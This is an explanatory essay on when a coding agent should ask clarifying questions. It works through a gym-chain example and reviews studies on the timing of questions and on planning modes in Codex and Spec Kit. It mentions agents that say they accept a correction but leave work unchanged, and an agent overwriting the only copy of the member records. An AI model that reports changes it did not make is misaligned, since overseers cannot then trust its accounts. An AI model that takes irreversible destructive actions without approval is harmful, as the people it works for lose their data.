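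Programmers know a less mathematical version of the argument as the "last responsible moment". Mary and Tom Poppendieck brought the idea to a wide audience in their 2003 book *Lean Software Development*, which adapted manufacturing practices to software. They discuss it in a chapter called "Decide as Late as Possible", directly after a discussion of options. They define it as the moment at which "failing to make a decision eliminates an important alternative", a definition quoted in Coding Horror's *The Last Responsible Moment*. They warn that if you wait longer, the decision is made by default. The decision deadline used here is a little stricter, since it also counts an alternative as lost when going back to it would take too much work.

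Wirfs-Brock (2011), in *Agile Architecture Myths #2*, lists the advice to make architecture decisions at the last responsible moment among the myths of agile development. Breur (2014), in *Why decide later?*, calls the moment a metaphor because the harm from delay does not suddenly jump at some point, and worries that people recognise the moment only once it has passed. The first criticism fits the refund rule, where rework climbs from one hour to six over a day and a half, and Saturday afternoon is a sensible deadline but not a sharp cutoff. It doesn't fit the overwrite, where the harm does jump within seconds. An agent with a written plan can also see such a moment coming, but it has to work out its deadlines again if the plan changes.

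Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, drew a related distinction between one-way and two-way doors in a letter to shareholders, quoted in NDTV's *Why Jeff Bezos Says Amazon Is the Best Place in the World*. One-way doors are decisions that are "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible", and they call for slow deliberation and consultation. Two-way doors are reversible decisions, and a light process is enough for them, according to his later letter *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*. Bezos also advises there that most decisions be made with about 70% of the information one would like to have.

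This is good advice for the receipt wording and the overwrite, which are clear examples of the two kinds. The refund rule starts as a two-way door but becomes harder to reverse with every task that builds on it. The 70% guideline is also easy to misapply, because having most of the information is not the same as being 70% sure. For example, the agent may have read every file the chain owns and still not know what the manager thinks about refunds.

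### Keeping a decision in one module

An agent can arrange its code so that fewer tasks depend on an answer. David Parnas described how in his 1972 paper *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*. His example was a small program that produces an index. It reads lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order.

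Parnas divided this program into modules in two ways. The first design followed the steps of the work, with one module each for input, rotating, sorting and output. All of them read the stored text directly, so each depended on how the text was laid out in memory. In the second design, each module hid one design decision from the others. Only the line-storage module depended on how the text was stored, and the other modules called it to get a character or a word. One likely change Parnas considered, a new way of packing characters into memory, would affect every module in the first design and only line storage in the second.

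In *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues later used a table to show which decisions in the same program depend on which others, and valued the designs with real-options techniques. Their results agreed with Parnas's conclusions. Boehm and Sullivan describe how Microsoft applied the same principle by building many applications from independent features, so that it could drop a feature late in development and still ship on time.

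In the gym's service, the agent could write one small function that takes a member and a cancellation date and returns the amount the chain owes. Under the default, it always returns zero. The page, the receipts and the accounts call this function and display the result. If the manager says on Monday that the chain refunds unused days, the agent changes one calculation and reruns the tests.

The isolation also has drawbacks. Parnas warned that his second design could run much more slowly if programmers implemented it carelessly, because the modules call each other so often. Speed would hardly matter for a few cancellations a day, but the agent has to write and test a refund line on the receipt and a refund column in the accounts, which the chain may never use. The function also protects only against changes that the agent foresaw. If the chain gives departing members a guest pass for the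 unused days, an amount of money can't represent it, and the page and receipts still have to change.

Whether isolating the refund rule is worth the effort depends on whether anyone can confirm the rule in time. With a 40% chance that "no refunds" is wrong, cutting the rework from 6 hours to 0.3 saves 0.4 × 5.7 = 2.28 hours on average. If nobody can answer before Monday, isolating the rule is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. If the manager is there on Friday, asking is better, because it takes only fifteen minutes. The agent might still isolate the rule if that is easy, since chains change their policies.

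For the old records, tidy code is no help. The equivalent precaution is to keep a second copy of the data.

### Whether late fixes cost more

The usual argument for settling everything early is that mistakes get far more expensive to fix as a project goes on. Barry Boehm, a software engineer who studied project costs, made the claim famous. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, report that finding and fixing a problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as it does during requirements and design. McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, cites an earlier estimate by Boehm and Papaccio that mistakes in requirements cost 50 to 200 times as much to fix if they reach users.

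Boehm and Basili qualified their own figure, putting the ratio closer to 5 to 1 for small systems where failure does little harm. Good architecture reduces the ratio even in large critical systems, because it confines most fixes to small, well-separated modules, as Parnas recommended.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) tested whether defects took more time to fix the longer they stayed in the product, using data from 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their time to the minute and recorded when each defect entered the product and when it was removed. Menzies and colleagues estimated the time per fix by dividing the time spent on a task, such as a review or a test, by the number of defects it removed.

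Mistakes found later mostly did not take significantly longer to fix. For mistakes in requirements, the median fix took 13 minutes when the mistake was found in a requirements review, 10 minutes in unit tests (tests of single pieces of code), 33 minutes when developers combined the pieces, and 24 minutes in tests of the whole system. These differences were not statistically significant. The only significant increase was for mistakes made in planning, where the median rose from 8 minutes in a requirements review to 24 in unit tests. The slowest tenth of fixes followed much the same pattern.

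Menzies and colleagues had no data from after delivery, so they could not test Boehm's best-known ratio, which compares fixes before and after delivery. But their results conflict with his older cost curve, which for large projects rises about a hundredfold before delivery. They say the curve came from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s. The individual data points are unpublished, and for two of the four companies it is unclear whether "cost" means working time or money. Later writers often repeated the claim without new evidence. One report on NASA projects listed nine sources for it, but only one used data from real projects.

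The newer data are also limited. All 171 projects followed the Team Software Process, which makes developers review their own work and inspect each other's, and two of the four authors worked for the institute that promotes it. The projects were also fairly small, with medians of six people and 61 days. Menzies and colleagues suggest that the effect may still occur in very large systems, or that modern tools and methods have reduced it. They conclude only that nobody should assume it always holds.

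Neither set of figures comes from coding agents, so applying them to the gym is partly guesswork. An agent can rewrite a page in minutes, which should flatten the curve further while the work is still only code. But the flat curve came from teams whose colleagues inspected each stage. An agent working alone over the weekend has no colleague to object to "no refunds", and its own tests will confirm that the service gives none. A typical defect in the logs was also much smaller than a mistaken policy. About a quarter were corrections to documentation, and the median fix took ten or fifteen minutes. Fixing a wrong refund rule that runs through four parts of a service would take far longer.

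Even if the agent can raise the refund question at Monday's handover, waiting is as good as asking on Friday only if it can redo all six hours of work in half an hour. Someone also has to check the new accounts, and a faster agent doesn't shorten that check.

Boehm's warning becomes more relevant after the first real charges. The agent may correct the calculation in a minute, but the chain still has to find the affected members, refund them and answer their emails.

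Boehm and Basili also found that about 80% of avoidable rework comes from 20% of the defects, and that hastily specified requirements are one of the main sources of it. So even when the median is low, a few mistakes can cause a great deal of rework, and those are the ones to ask about.

### When nobody can repair the error

Averages are even less informative about irreversible errors. If an agent runs a thousand commands over the weekend and one of them destroys the chain's member records, its error rate is 0.1%, which would look excellent in a performance report despite the loss.

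Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the standard goal of online learning is inadequate when some mistakes can't be undone. Online learning is the study of programs that improve as they act. It usually judges them by regret, the gap between their results and those of a good reference policy, and the standard goal is for average regret per step to approach zero. A program can meet that goal while making any number of mistakes, as long as they become rare enough. It typically learns by trying things out, which is unacceptable if it might try deleting the only copy of the data.

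In Plaut and colleagues' model, the agent sees a new situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent's score is its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, which is the product of the chances at each step. This is much harsher than averaging them. An agent that is 99% safe at each step has an average of 99%, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

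The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through safely minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want regret to approach zero as the run gets longer, while the agent asks the mentor for help less and less often. They first show that no method can guarantee both in general. If the share of steps on which an agent asks falls to zero, its regret approaches 1 in some cases, where the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause it.

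The proof divides the situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks few questions has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries a tiny risk, but the agent makes many of them. In a run of a million steps with 10,000 sections and an average risk of 1 in 40,000 per wrong guess, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the correct action for at most 1,000 sections. It guesses wrong on roughly 450,000 steps, and its chance of getting through them all is about 1 in 77,000.

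The second result gives conditions under which the need to ask fades. Both results assume local generalization, which Plaut and colleagues define to mean that if the agent copies the mentor's action from a similar situation, the extra risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The second result also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a family of policies that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. The family must have either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension, and in the VC case the situations must also not cluster too tightly. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of answers the family can produce. The sections in the impossibility proof break this condition because their correct actions can form any pattern.

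Under these conditions, a fairly simple algorithm works. The agent keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. It asks the mentor what to do on a small, random share of steps. On the other steps, it picks a policy according to the weights and takes the action that policy recommends if the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar enough situation. Otherwise it asks. The weights keep mistakes infrequent, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

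The guarantee strengthens slowly as the run gets longer. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound on the number of questions in T steps grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. With one feature, the bound on the share of steps spent asking falls as T^(−1/6), so the run has to be a million times longer to cut that bound to a tenth of its value. With ten features, it falls as T^(−1/42). These are upper limits, and a real agent might need far fewer questions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that questions will become rare within a weekend.

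After years of working for the same gym chain, an agent might reasonably delete a set of temporary files without asking, if the manager had already approved several such deletions. But the old member records would still be unlike anything the manager had approved. The agent also couldn't conclude from earlier harmless deletions that deleting the records was safe, because in the model, as in most real work, it never observes how close an action came to disaster.

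The guarantee also depends on how good the mentor's answers are. If the manager approves the overwrite without knowing about the audit in spring, an agent that follows that answer still loses the records.

An agent may get only one attempt at a job it must do well, and some of its actions may permanently change what it can do next. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether any method can then keep both the agent's regret and its number of questions growing more slowly than the length of the run. The gym's project is much like this, with one set of records and one weekend. On Sunday evening, the agent should leave the old records in place unless the manager agreed on Friday to have them overwritten.

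## How an answer loses value once work has begun

In the gym example, correcting a wrong refund rule takes one hour once the cancellation routine exists and six hours once the accounts exist, but those figures are guesses. Two experiments from 2026 measured how delay affects real agents. Gulati and colleagues withheld information from each task and supplied it at a fixed point in the run. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had agents question a simulated client, and compared agents that had to finish asking before they wrote any code with agents that could keep asking as they coded.

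### Supplying the answer at fixed points

Gulati and colleagues used 84 of the shortened tasks from LHAW, each lacking known information about the goal, a constraint, an input or the context. Thirty-six came from MCP-Atlas, where agents answer requests by calling tools such as databases and search services. Another 30 were office tasks from TheAgentCompany, and 18 were repairs to real code from SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all 84, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only the MCP-Atlas tasks.

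Each model tried each task three times under each of seven conditions, for 6,048 runs in total. In one condition the agent had complete instructions from the start, and in another it never received the missing piece. In the other five it received the piece 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the way through. Gulati and colleagues set these points by first measuring how many actions the model needed on average with complete instructions, counting each tool call or message as one action. If it needed 20, the 30% point was the sixth action. The missing piece was worded as an afterthought from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents couldn't ask questions in these runs, so the results don't depend on whether they had noticed the gap.

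### The commitment model

Gulati and colleagues explain the effect of delay by commitment, C_d(t), which they define as the share of an agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing information. The letter d stands for its type. Commitment limits what a late answer can achieve:

VOI_d(t) ≤ VOI_d(0) · (1 − C_d(t))

Here VOI_d(0) is the value of having the information from the start, and VOI_d(t) is its value at time t. If complete instructions raise the success rate by 40 points and half the work so far depends on the missing information, a late answer can add at most 20 points. It may add less, because the agent also has to reconcile the answer with the work it has already done.

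The model predicts a different curve for each type of information. The goal and the context affect almost every action, so commitment to a wrong guess should climb steeply at the start. An input matters only in the steps that use it, and the agent may find it by exploring, so commitment should grow more steadily. A constraint can go unnoticed until the agent violates it, and learning of it late may disrupt finished work.

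The inequality assumes that nobody can undo committed actions. That is true of a sent email, but an agent with enough time can rewrite most code. The definition of C also gives odd results early in a run. If the first action depends on the goal, C is already 1, so any later answer should be worth nothing, even though redoing one action is easy. The model makes more sense if C means the committed share of the whole job. Then commitment to the gym's refund rule stays at zero until the agent starts the cancellation routine on Saturday afternoon, and reaches half by Sunday night, when four of the weekend's eight tasks depend on the rule. An agent that did the cancellation work first would reach the same commitment much sooner.

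### Results for tool use and code repair

The scores below are pass@3, the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A case is one model working on one task.

| Missing information | Complete instructions | Answer at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use (18 cases) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, tool use (28 cases) | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
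| Goal, code repair (21 cases) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Constraint, code repair (31 cases) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Input, code repair (24 cases) | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

In tool use, knowing the goal from the start doubled the success rate, from 0.40 to 0.80. An answer that came 10% of the way through the work achieved nearly the same rate, but an answer at 30% achieved only a quarter of the gain, and by 70% there was no gain. In one task, the user wanted data suitable for a spreadsheet, and without guidance the models produced JSON, a format meant for programs. When the request for CSV came at 10%, the agent produced CSV from the beginning. When it came at 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

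Gulati and colleagues describe information about inputs as losing value more gradually and staying useful until about halfway through a run. Its curve is flatter, but it starts from a smaller gain. Complete instructions added 24 points, an answer at 10% of the run added 13, and an answer at 30% or 50% added only 3. By the 30% mark, an answer about inputs had therefore lost about seven eighths of its value, while an answer about goals had lost three quarters. The tool-use results give little reason to wait until the middle of a run to ask about inputs.

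Answers kept their value longer in code repair than in the tool-use tasks. Even when it came 90% of the way through the work, an answer about the goal raised success from 0.46 to 0.71, about two thirds of the gain from complete instructions. Late answers about constraints and inputs delivered roughly half or more of their full gain. This may be because an agent repairing code can go back and change a file, whereas the tool-use tasks were short and the agent had often finished before a late answer came.

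We can learn little about timing from the remaining results. In TheAgentCompany, agents with complete instructions succeeded on only 20% of the goal cases, 29% of the input cases and none of the constraint cases, so a late answer could not lower success much. In tool use, agents scored 0.12 with or without the constraints. There were only five context cases in tool use and twelve in code repair, where agents did slightly better without the information.

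### Late answers compared with no answer

The study's abstract makes the stronger claim that an answer of any type after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The results support this in only a few places. The clearest case is input information in tool use, where agents scored 0.32 and 0.25 with late answers, against 0.33 with no answer. Late answers about goals made almost no difference in tool use. In code repair, answers about goals, constraints and inputs given 70% and 90% of the way through the work all improved on no answer, by 12 to 35 points.

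None of these comparisons is precise. Each case gets three attempts and passes if any one succeeds, so the tool-use scores for goals at 10, 30, 50 and 70% represent 14, 9, 8 and 7 passes out of 18 cases. The early drop is five cases, and each later drop is one. The low score for the latest input answers is 7 passes out of 28, and two more would have brought it almost level with no answer. Gulati and colleagues also looked for the latest point at which an answer still helped significantly, but found one only for goals and constraints, at 30% of the run, and only when the gap made the task fail outright. The benefit of late answers in code repair is therefore plausible, because it appears in all three rows, but no single row proves it.

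The runs were also short. Tool-use tasks took between 6 and 20 actions, so "10% of the run" meant the first or second action, which is practically the same as asking before the start. Code repairs took between 1 and 121 actions, and when a task needed only one, all five answers arrived at the same moment. The gym's agent will take far more actions over the weekend and might spend the first tenth of them reading the old script without committing to anything, so the percentages can't be converted into an hour by which it should ask.

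Gulati and colleagues argue that the effects of timing depend mainly on the task rather than the model, because the models' results were correlated. The correlations were 0.78 to 0.87 on TheAgentCompany and 0.34 to 0.67 overall, where 1 is perfect agreement. But these correlations compare success on individual tasks, so they also reflect how hard each task is. If three models fail the same office task no matter when the answer arrives, their results on it will match perfectly, but the match provides no information about the effects of timing.

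Late answers led to some wasted work even when the agent succeeded. Gulati and colleagues counted how many of the agent's actions before each answer were absent from runs with complete instructions. In the office tasks, the share of such actions was zero when the answer came 10% of the way through and 21.7% when it came at 90%. In tool use the share rose from 38.4% to 52.9%, and in code repair the average count rose from 0.7 actions to 10.4. They treat these figures as an upper limit on waste, since some of the extra actions were useful. For example, an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records lists the tables and looks inside them, which also teaches it how the database is organized.

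### When the models chose to ask

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash decide when to ask questions. Each model worked through 100 sessions on seven office tasks, and a simulated user supplied the missing information on request.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Successful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
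| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | – |

Almost three quarters of the first questions came between 25% and 50% of the way through the work. Judging by the tool-use results, a question about the goal has lost most of its value by then.

The models could choose when to ask, but their instructions warned that critical information might be missing and told them to use the question tool to get it. Gemini never used the tool, and the other two usually began work before asking. A similar instruction given to a coding agent on Friday evening may therefore not be enough to make it ask that evening. All three models now have successors, which may behave differently.

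GPT-5.2 asked questions far more often than Claude but succeeded less often. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the quality of the questions might matter more than their number, while acknowledging that the models differ in other ways. But they also describe GPT-5.2's questions as more specific than Claude's, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

### Asking before coding or during it

Li and colleagues studied longer projects, using 100 tasks they built from software jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and some working materials. It questions a simulated client that has the complete requirements, while another model checks each reply for accuracy and for details the agent did not ask about. The agent can ask any number of questions and decides when to stop.

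At that point the conversation freezes, and two separate runs start from it. In one, the agent builds the software without further help and passes the task only if the software passes every acceptance test. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wants, 512 across the 100 tasks, which measure how well it understood the client. The runs are separate so that the questions don't give the agent hints while it builds.

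Nine models passed between 39% (GLM-5.3 Flash) and 67% (GPT-6 Astra) of the tasks. They scored between 71.8% and 87.5% on understanding, and the models with higher scores generally also built more working software.

Li and colleagues then gave two of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, the same 100 tasks under other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Tasks passed, GPT-5.6 Luna | Tasks passed, GLM-5.3 Flash |
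|---|---|---|
| No contact with the client | 6% | 5% |
| Questions allowed during coding | 26% | 13% |
| Questions only before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

For Luna, asking questions before coding closed 62% of the gap between having no contact with the client and having complete requirements. For Flash, it closed 52%. Part of the gap remains because agents stop asking too soon. Across the nine models, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements when the agent ended a typical conversation.

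Luna and Flash did much worse when they could keep asking questions during the work. There were 30 tasks that Luna passed only when it had to finish its questions first, and seven that it passed only when it could keep asking. For Flash, the figures were 29 and three. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. But asking questions during coding still led to better results than having no contact, which is further evidence against the idea that a late answer is worse than none.

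Li and colleagues suggest that this may happen because agents confuse old assumptions with new answers. While coding, an agent makes guesses, writes code based on them, receives a reply that contradicts one of them, and revises some of the code. After several such rounds, it may no longer know which statements are current. Consistent with this explanation, scores for understanding the requirements fell from 71.8% to 59.0% for Luna and from 73.2% to 50.9% for Flash, even though the agents had more chances to ask questions.

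A simpler possibility is that an agent that can always ask later has less reason to be thorough at the start, and may never return to its open questions once it is busy coding. It would then understand less because it had learned fewer of the requirements. Li and colleagues don't report how many requirements the agents obtained under each arrangement, so their comparison can't separate the two explanations. Both favour a thorough round of questions at intake.

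The timing comparison covers only two models, both from the weaker half of the field. They are by far the cheapest, at about $0.10 per task compared with $5.39 for GPT-6 Astra. A stronger model may be better at tracking which of its guesses an answer has replaced, but nobody has run the timing comparison with one on these tasks.

The simulated client also makes early questions look more useful than they might be with a real person, because it has every answer on the first day. The gym's manager may not know which columns the monthly accounts need until they see a page. In the original Upwork conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements that came up after the first request did so in the first quarter of the conversation. The other 31% came up later, perhaps because the freelancer had not asked or the client had not yet thought of them.

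The requirements in SWE-Clar never change, either. If a real client had changed a requirement, Li and colleagues used the final version throughout. An agent that settles every requirement at the start and ignores later changes would do well on this benchmark but badly with a client who changes their mind. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested models on long web-navigation tasks in which users added to or revised their goals partway through, and found that even powerful models had difficulty adapting.

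### Assumptions that survive the answer

*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that old guesses persist. It tested two models in short dialogues about writing, planning and coding, giving them the same information in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 50.0% of the time when the clarification came first, and 42.8% when it followed the ambiguous request. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 55.4% and 45.7%.

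A judge model also checked the final answers for traces of the abandoned reading and found about twice as many in code as in prose, with average scores of 0.256 and 0.125. An early assumption in a program can be harder to remove than a sentence because it can shape the program's data structures and the way its parts connect. In coding tasks the models acknowledged the correction 93.5% of the time but changed their work accordingly only 86.4% of the time. If the gym's agent replies on Monday that it understands the chain gives refunds, that is weak evidence that every page now reflects them.

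In a small follow-up test, Lin and colleagues told the models to discard their earlier assumptions after the clarification and rebuild from the corrected request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the judge found no remaining traces of those assumptions. Lin and colleagues present this as a check on the mechanism, not as a fix. The models are now old, one of them also served as the judge, and part of the difference between the two orders could reflect how models weigh recent text.

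*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) had earlier described the same pattern in chatbots, which guessed at missing details, proposed a solution too soon and then relied on their own wrong attempts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against applying that study's 39% drop in performance to coding agents, because compiler errors and failing tests may correct some wrong assumptions, while half-finished code may entrench others. It recommends that, after a correction, the agent rewrite the accepted decisions and open questions into a single specification and restart from that, rather than piece together the current requirements from a long conversation.

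A wrong assumption can also damage later work that has nothing to do with the original question. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, where each request built on the code left by the previous ones. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from sound code, and the agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the failing tests. The agents had full specifications, so their mistakes were bugs rather than misjudgments about a client, and these figures measure only how errors spread. But a wrong assumption about a refund rule would spread in a similar way.

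These results show that the earlier formula for the expected hours lost by deferring a question, p · R(t) + (1 − q) · c(t), is incomplete. It includes the R(t) hours of rework once the answer arrives, but not the time lost later if part of a wrong default survives that rework. If m is the chance that part of a wrong default survives, and L is the hours this takes later, deferring adds another p · m · L hours on average. Suppose the agent keeps the refund rule in one place and asks at Monday's handover. The earlier formula gave 0.17 hours for this, compared with 0.25 for asking on Friday. With p = 0.4, an illustrative m of 10% and an L of five hours, the new term adds 0.20 hours, which brings the total to 0.37, so the agent should ask on Friday. With the same p and L, waiting is better only if m is below 4%.

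### Requirements that emerge during the work

In many projects the client can't supply all the requirements at the start. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SWE-INTERACT*, using 75 tasks from existing coding benchmarks. Their simulated user imitates a common kind of developer, one who writes short, critical messages. It starts with a brief description of the task, inspects the agent's files after each version, and reveals further requirements one at a time, in about seven messages per run.

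The agents did worse than when they had the complete task at the start. GPT 5.5's score fell from 48.0% to 24.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 50.7% to 26.7%. Three weaker models fell by 2.5 to 12 points. GPT 5.5 also needed almost four times as many steps, and its average cost per task rose from $2.78 to $9.84. With 150 runs per model, the margin of error on the lower scores is about seven points, so the drops for the two strongest models are clear, but the smallest drop could be due to chance.

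Missing information explains only part of the decline. For several models, including Opus 4.8, the final code addressed more than 90% of the task's goals on average, according to a judge model, yet it usually failed the tests. In 287 failed runs, Raghavendra and colleagues found that about a third of the problems were technical bugs and another third were requirements that the user had stated earlier but the agent never implemented. Misunderstandings made up about 14%. In another 12%, the simulated user had failed to mention something necessary, which is a flaw in the test.

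Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, found the opposite. They gave 12 models 61 tasks, with the specification provided either all at once or in stages. The final requirements and tests were the same. On average, the models completed 40.3% of the tasks when they got the full specification at once and 51.6% when they got it in stages. Every model did better in stages. When the user also reported failures along the way, completion rose to 64.1%.

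The difference probably comes from what the later messages contained. In Feng and colleagues' tasks, each stage adds behaviour that depends on earlier stages, and no later message withdraws a requirement. For example, one task first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes in a drawing program, and then for connectors that follow when the user drags a shape. The agent can build the menu properly without knowing about the dragging. In SWE-INTERACT, the user often objects to something the agent has already built, such as the names of settings or the way other programs must call a function, and the agent has to replace it.

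Feng and colleagues' agents had one session to work from the full specification, but when the requirements came in stages, each new stage gave them another chance to work on the code. Some of the improvement may come from this extra work and from having fewer things to attend to at once, rather than from receiving the information later. Even when new requirements only added to earlier ones, 11.4% of the features that had passed their checks failed a later one. An agent that takes requirements in stages should therefore rerun its earlier tests after each stage.

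### Which unknowns can wait

An unknown can wait if its answer will add to the finished work, but should be settled first if the answer might replace some of it. Suppose the manager hasn't decided whether head office should get a monthly list of cancellations. The list would use data that the service stores anyway, so the agent can build everything else and add the list on Monday. The refund rule should be settled first because changing it later would alter several finished parts of the service. Both questions are about what the agent should deliver, so the type of missing information isn't enough to decide which unknowns can wait.

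The type of question is still a useful first guide to when the agent should ask it. Questions about the goal, such as whether the new service replaces the old script or runs beside it, should come at the start because almost everything depends on the answer. The agent can usually look for a missing input before it asks, but should raise the question before it writes code that relies on a particular source. A question about a constraint, such as when the nightly job must finish, can wait until the agent reaches the code that depends on it. A question can also wait if the client can't yet answer it reliably.

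If the agent forgets to ask about refunds on Friday, it should still ask on Monday. In the code-repair and Upwork tasks, a late answer generally led to better results than no answer. Once the manager replies, the agent should first correct the written specification, then use it to redo every task that depended on the old rule, including the help page.

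## How current tools sort unknowns at intake

Several coding tools now have a planning mode, in which the agent reads the code and questions the user before it builds anything. GitHub (2026) added one to its command-line agent, Copilot CLI, in January, and Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* announces a similar one. Two published procedures are detailed enough to try on the gym's request. They are OpenAI's prompt for plan mode in Codex and the clarify command in Spec Kit, GitHub's toolkit for specifying software before an agent writes it.

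### Codex plan mode

OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends plan mode for tasks that are complex, ambiguous or hard to describe. The user switches it on with a command or a key press, and the agent follows a prompt that OpenAI revised several times in late January 2026. The version in *plan prompt (#9975)* lets the agent read and search files and run tests, but not edit the project's files or run commands meant to carry out the work. If the user tells the agent to start building, it plans the work instead.

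The agent works in three phases:

1. It explores the code and the system, and settles everything it can that way. It may ask a question only after it has exhausted reasonable exploration.
2. It asks what the person wants until it can state the goal, the criteria for success, the audience, the scope, the constraints and the main preferences. While any high-impact ambiguity remains, it must ask rather than plan.
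3. It asks how to build the software until the specification covers the interfaces, the flow of data, failure cases, tests, release and any migration of old data.

OpenAI separates discoverable facts from preferences, much as the gym example does. The agent looks up the facts and asks about preferences early, offering two to four mutually exclusive options and recommending one as the default. If the person doesn't answer, the agent uses the default and records it in the plan as an assumption.

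OpenAI sets no maximum on the agent's questions and encourages it to ask many, but no trivial ones. Each should concern a decision that would materially change the plan, an important assumption, or information the agent can't find by exploring. OpenAI deleted an earlier line that suggested sending questions in batches of four to ten.

The finished plan must be "decision complete", so that another engineer or agent could build from it without making any decisions. Before the revision, the agent could finish the plan once the remaining unknowns were low-impact and listed as assumptions. The revised prompt still requires the list but no longer requires the unknowns on it to be low-impact. If the manager never replies, the agent can therefore list an important preference as an assumption.

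OpenAI's *Plan mode prompt (#10238)*, dated 30 January, no longer requires the agent's plan to give exact file paths and function names. The plan needs only the important changes to the code's interfaces, test scenarios, and the agent's assumptions and defaults. This returns some decisions to the implementer, but an agent can change them later in seconds. In another revision, which Baumann co-wrote, the agent shows the user a short summary and drafts the full plan only after the user approves it. A manager who would never read a ten-page plan might still notice "no refunds" in a five-line summary.

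### Spec Kit's clarify command

Spec Kit divides a project into a specification, a plan, a list of tasks and the implementation, and GitHub describes each phase as producing a document that feeds the next. The clarify command comes between the specification and the plan. Its instructions, in an early copy called *clarify.md*, take the agent through these steps:

1. Read the specification and rate ten categories as clear, partial or missing. They include the scope, the data, the user's path through the software, performance and security, outside services, edge cases, terminology and the signs that the work is finished.
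2. Draft a question for each partial or missing category, unless the answer wouldn't materially change how anyone builds or tests the software, or the matter belongs in planning.
3. Keep at most five questions. If more than five categories remain unresolved, rank them by impact × uncertainty.
4. Ask one question at a time. The user must be able to answer by choosing from two to five options or in no more than five words.
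5. After each answer, record it in the specification, correct the passages it affects, delete any text that now contradicts it, and save the file.
6. Stop when the critical ambiguities are settled, the user has had enough, or the agent has asked five questions. Then report on every category.

A later version, preserved in kbrdn1's adapted copy, *speckit.clarify*, adds a recommended answer to each question. The user can accept it by typing "yes".

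The correction in step 5 is a useful precaution, because Lin and colleagues found that an agent's work often retains traces of an abandoned interpretation after a clarification. If the agent only added "refund unused days" to the end of the gym's specification and left "no refunds" in the middle, whoever planned the work would have to guess which was current.

In the closing report, each category has one of four labels. "Resolved" means it was incomplete and the agent has dealt with it. "Clear" means it was sufficient from the start. "Outstanding" means it is still incomplete but has little impact. "Deferred" means it exceeds the question limit or is better suited to planning.

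### The gym's request in both tools

The table applies the two sets of instructions to the gym's five unknowns. A real agent may not follow them this closely.

| Unknown | Codex plan mode | Spec Kit clarify |
|---|---|---|
| Refund after a mid-month cancellation | Ask, with a recommended option | Ask, near the top of the ranking |
| Payment provider in the existing code | Find it in the old script | Ask, or defer to planning |
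| Wording of the receipt email | Adopt a default | Leave out as a matter of style |
| Overwriting old member records | Ask when planning the migration | Ask, if it ranks among the first five |
| Nightly job finishing in time | Ask for the hour, assume a running time, plan a test | Ask for the hour, defer the running time |

Codex does better on the payment provider because the agent must explore before it asks. The clarify command starts with the specification, and its instructions don't include checking the existing code for an answer. An agent might check anyway, but it could also use one of its five questions to ask for a name that is in a settings file.

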